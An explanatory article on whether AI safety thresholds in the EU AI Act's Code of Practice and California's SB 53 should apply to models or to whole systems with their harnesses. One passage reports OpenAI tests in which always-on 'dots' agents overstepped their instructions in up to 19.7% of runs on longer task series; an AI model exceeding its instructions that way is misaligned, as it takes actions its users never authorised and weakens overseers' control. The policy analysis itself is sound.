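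Anthropic would almost certainly have to consider Perplexity's product when testing the next Opus model under this rule. But it couldn't easily reproduce Perplexity's search engine, so it would have to decide which substitutes count as equivalent.

The Code also requires a safety margin that allows for incomplete elicitation and later gains in ability, but it doesn't specify how large the margin must be. It suggests that 20 working days is enough time for most tests, which is close to METR's month.

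Developers must also state which foreseeable changes would undermine their case for releasing the model. New tools, more computing power per task or new products built on the model can require an updated report. In the invented example, the new harness would probably require one, but only once the developer knew about it. Developers normally have to update the reports for their most capable models at least every six months, which limits how long such a change could go unnoticed.

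The Act's rules for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025, with the Commission due to start enforcing them a year later, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

### California's compute threshold

California's SB 53 determines which models it covers solely by the amount of computation used to train them. Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains that a frontier model is a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including those used in later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Legislators narrowed the bill to exclude models below this threshold, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly.

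The computing power that a harness uses after training doesn't count toward the total. If a company uses reinforcement learning to teach a model to plan its searches, that training adds to the total, but getting the same behaviour from a harness doesn't, even if the harness makes the model just as capable.

A compute threshold is useful because a developer can check whether a model meets it before any safety test, without choosing a harness. But compute is only a rough proxy for danger. A model trained with slightly less than 10²⁶ operations falls outside the definition no matter how much a harness adds to its abilities.

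The people who led the drafting of the EU Code's safety chapter had a different concern about the Act's lower threshold of 10²⁵ operations. They wrote the rules with 5 to 15 developers in mind, but expected that hundreds of models could pass the threshold within a few years. They suggested that the Commission also consider thresholds based on ability. Whether the rules applied to a model would then depend partly on the choice of harness.

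### One company's model in another company's harness

In the EU, the provider of a general-purpose model is the organisation that develops it, or has someone develop it, and puts it on the market. For Claude models, this is Anthropic Ireland. A company that builds a product around Claude would normally be the provider of an AI system, because adding a harness doesn't create a new model.

The model rules still apply to a developer that sells only a finished product. Under the definitions in the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), a developer that puts its model into its own system and sells that system has generally placed the model on the market. This would matter for a product like OpenAI's first deep research agent, which ran on a specially trained model that customers couldn't call separately.

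When one company develops the model and another builds a product on it, most of the duty to foresee large-scale dangers falls on the developer, although the product company knows more about the harness. Developers who sign the Code recognise the importance of working with the companies that build on their models, and they have to tell those companies how to report serious incidents. However, the Code doesn't bind a product company that hasn't signed it, and an incident report comes too late to prevent the first incident.

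SB 53 applies to whoever trained a frontier model or started its training. A company that only builds a harness therefore isn't a frontier developer, however powerful its product is. The law also doesn't make developers liable for what others do with their models, according to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*. SB 53 thus assigns little responsibility for the risk that another company's harness adds to a model, though other laws, such as those on negligence, might still apply to either company.

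### Whether thresholds should apply to models or systems

The case for applying thresholds to systems is that models cause harm through the systems they run in. A model can't send an email or delete a file until a harness gives it a way to do so. The harness also contains many of the protections, such as monitors and requests for the user's permission. A threshold for the model alone applies equally to an agent that only reads web pages and one that holds a company's passwords.

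OpenAI's tests of dots, its always-on agents, support this view. Dots run on GPT-6 Astra in a different harness from Codex. Severe misbehaviour in simulated workplaces was similarly rare in both harnesses, but dots also had to handle long series of tasks with changing permissions. When OpenAI increased the number of tasks between the first and last from five to ten, the share of runs in which dots moderately overstepped their instructions rose from 8.6% to 19.7%, an increase that single-task tests wouldn't have revealed.

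The case for applying thresholds to models is partly practical. Testing 50 harnesses for 20 working days each would take one team about four years, and many of the harnesses would have changed by then. Criminals won't submit theirs for testing. A developer can restrict or withdraw a model it hosts, which affects every harness that uses it, but nobody can recall a free harness that thousands of people have downloaded.

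OpenAI gave dots the same biology and cybersecurity risk levels as Astra instead of reporting new tests of those abilities. This is reasonable for cybersecurity, because Astra was already at the highest level. In biology, Astra is one level lower, so a stronger harness could in principle raise it to the highest level. Reusing a level works only if the original tests brought out nearly everything the model could do.

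Whether a safety threshold should apply to the model or the whole system depends on the kind of risk. People who want to misuse a model can pick whichever harness works best, so for misuse it makes sense to set the threshold for the model, test it in several strong harnesses and add a margin to the best score. For accidents and unauthorised actions, the tools and permissions matter more, and the company that chose them is in the best position to test the finished system. It would have to test only its own product, which avoids most of the problem of having too many harnesses to test.
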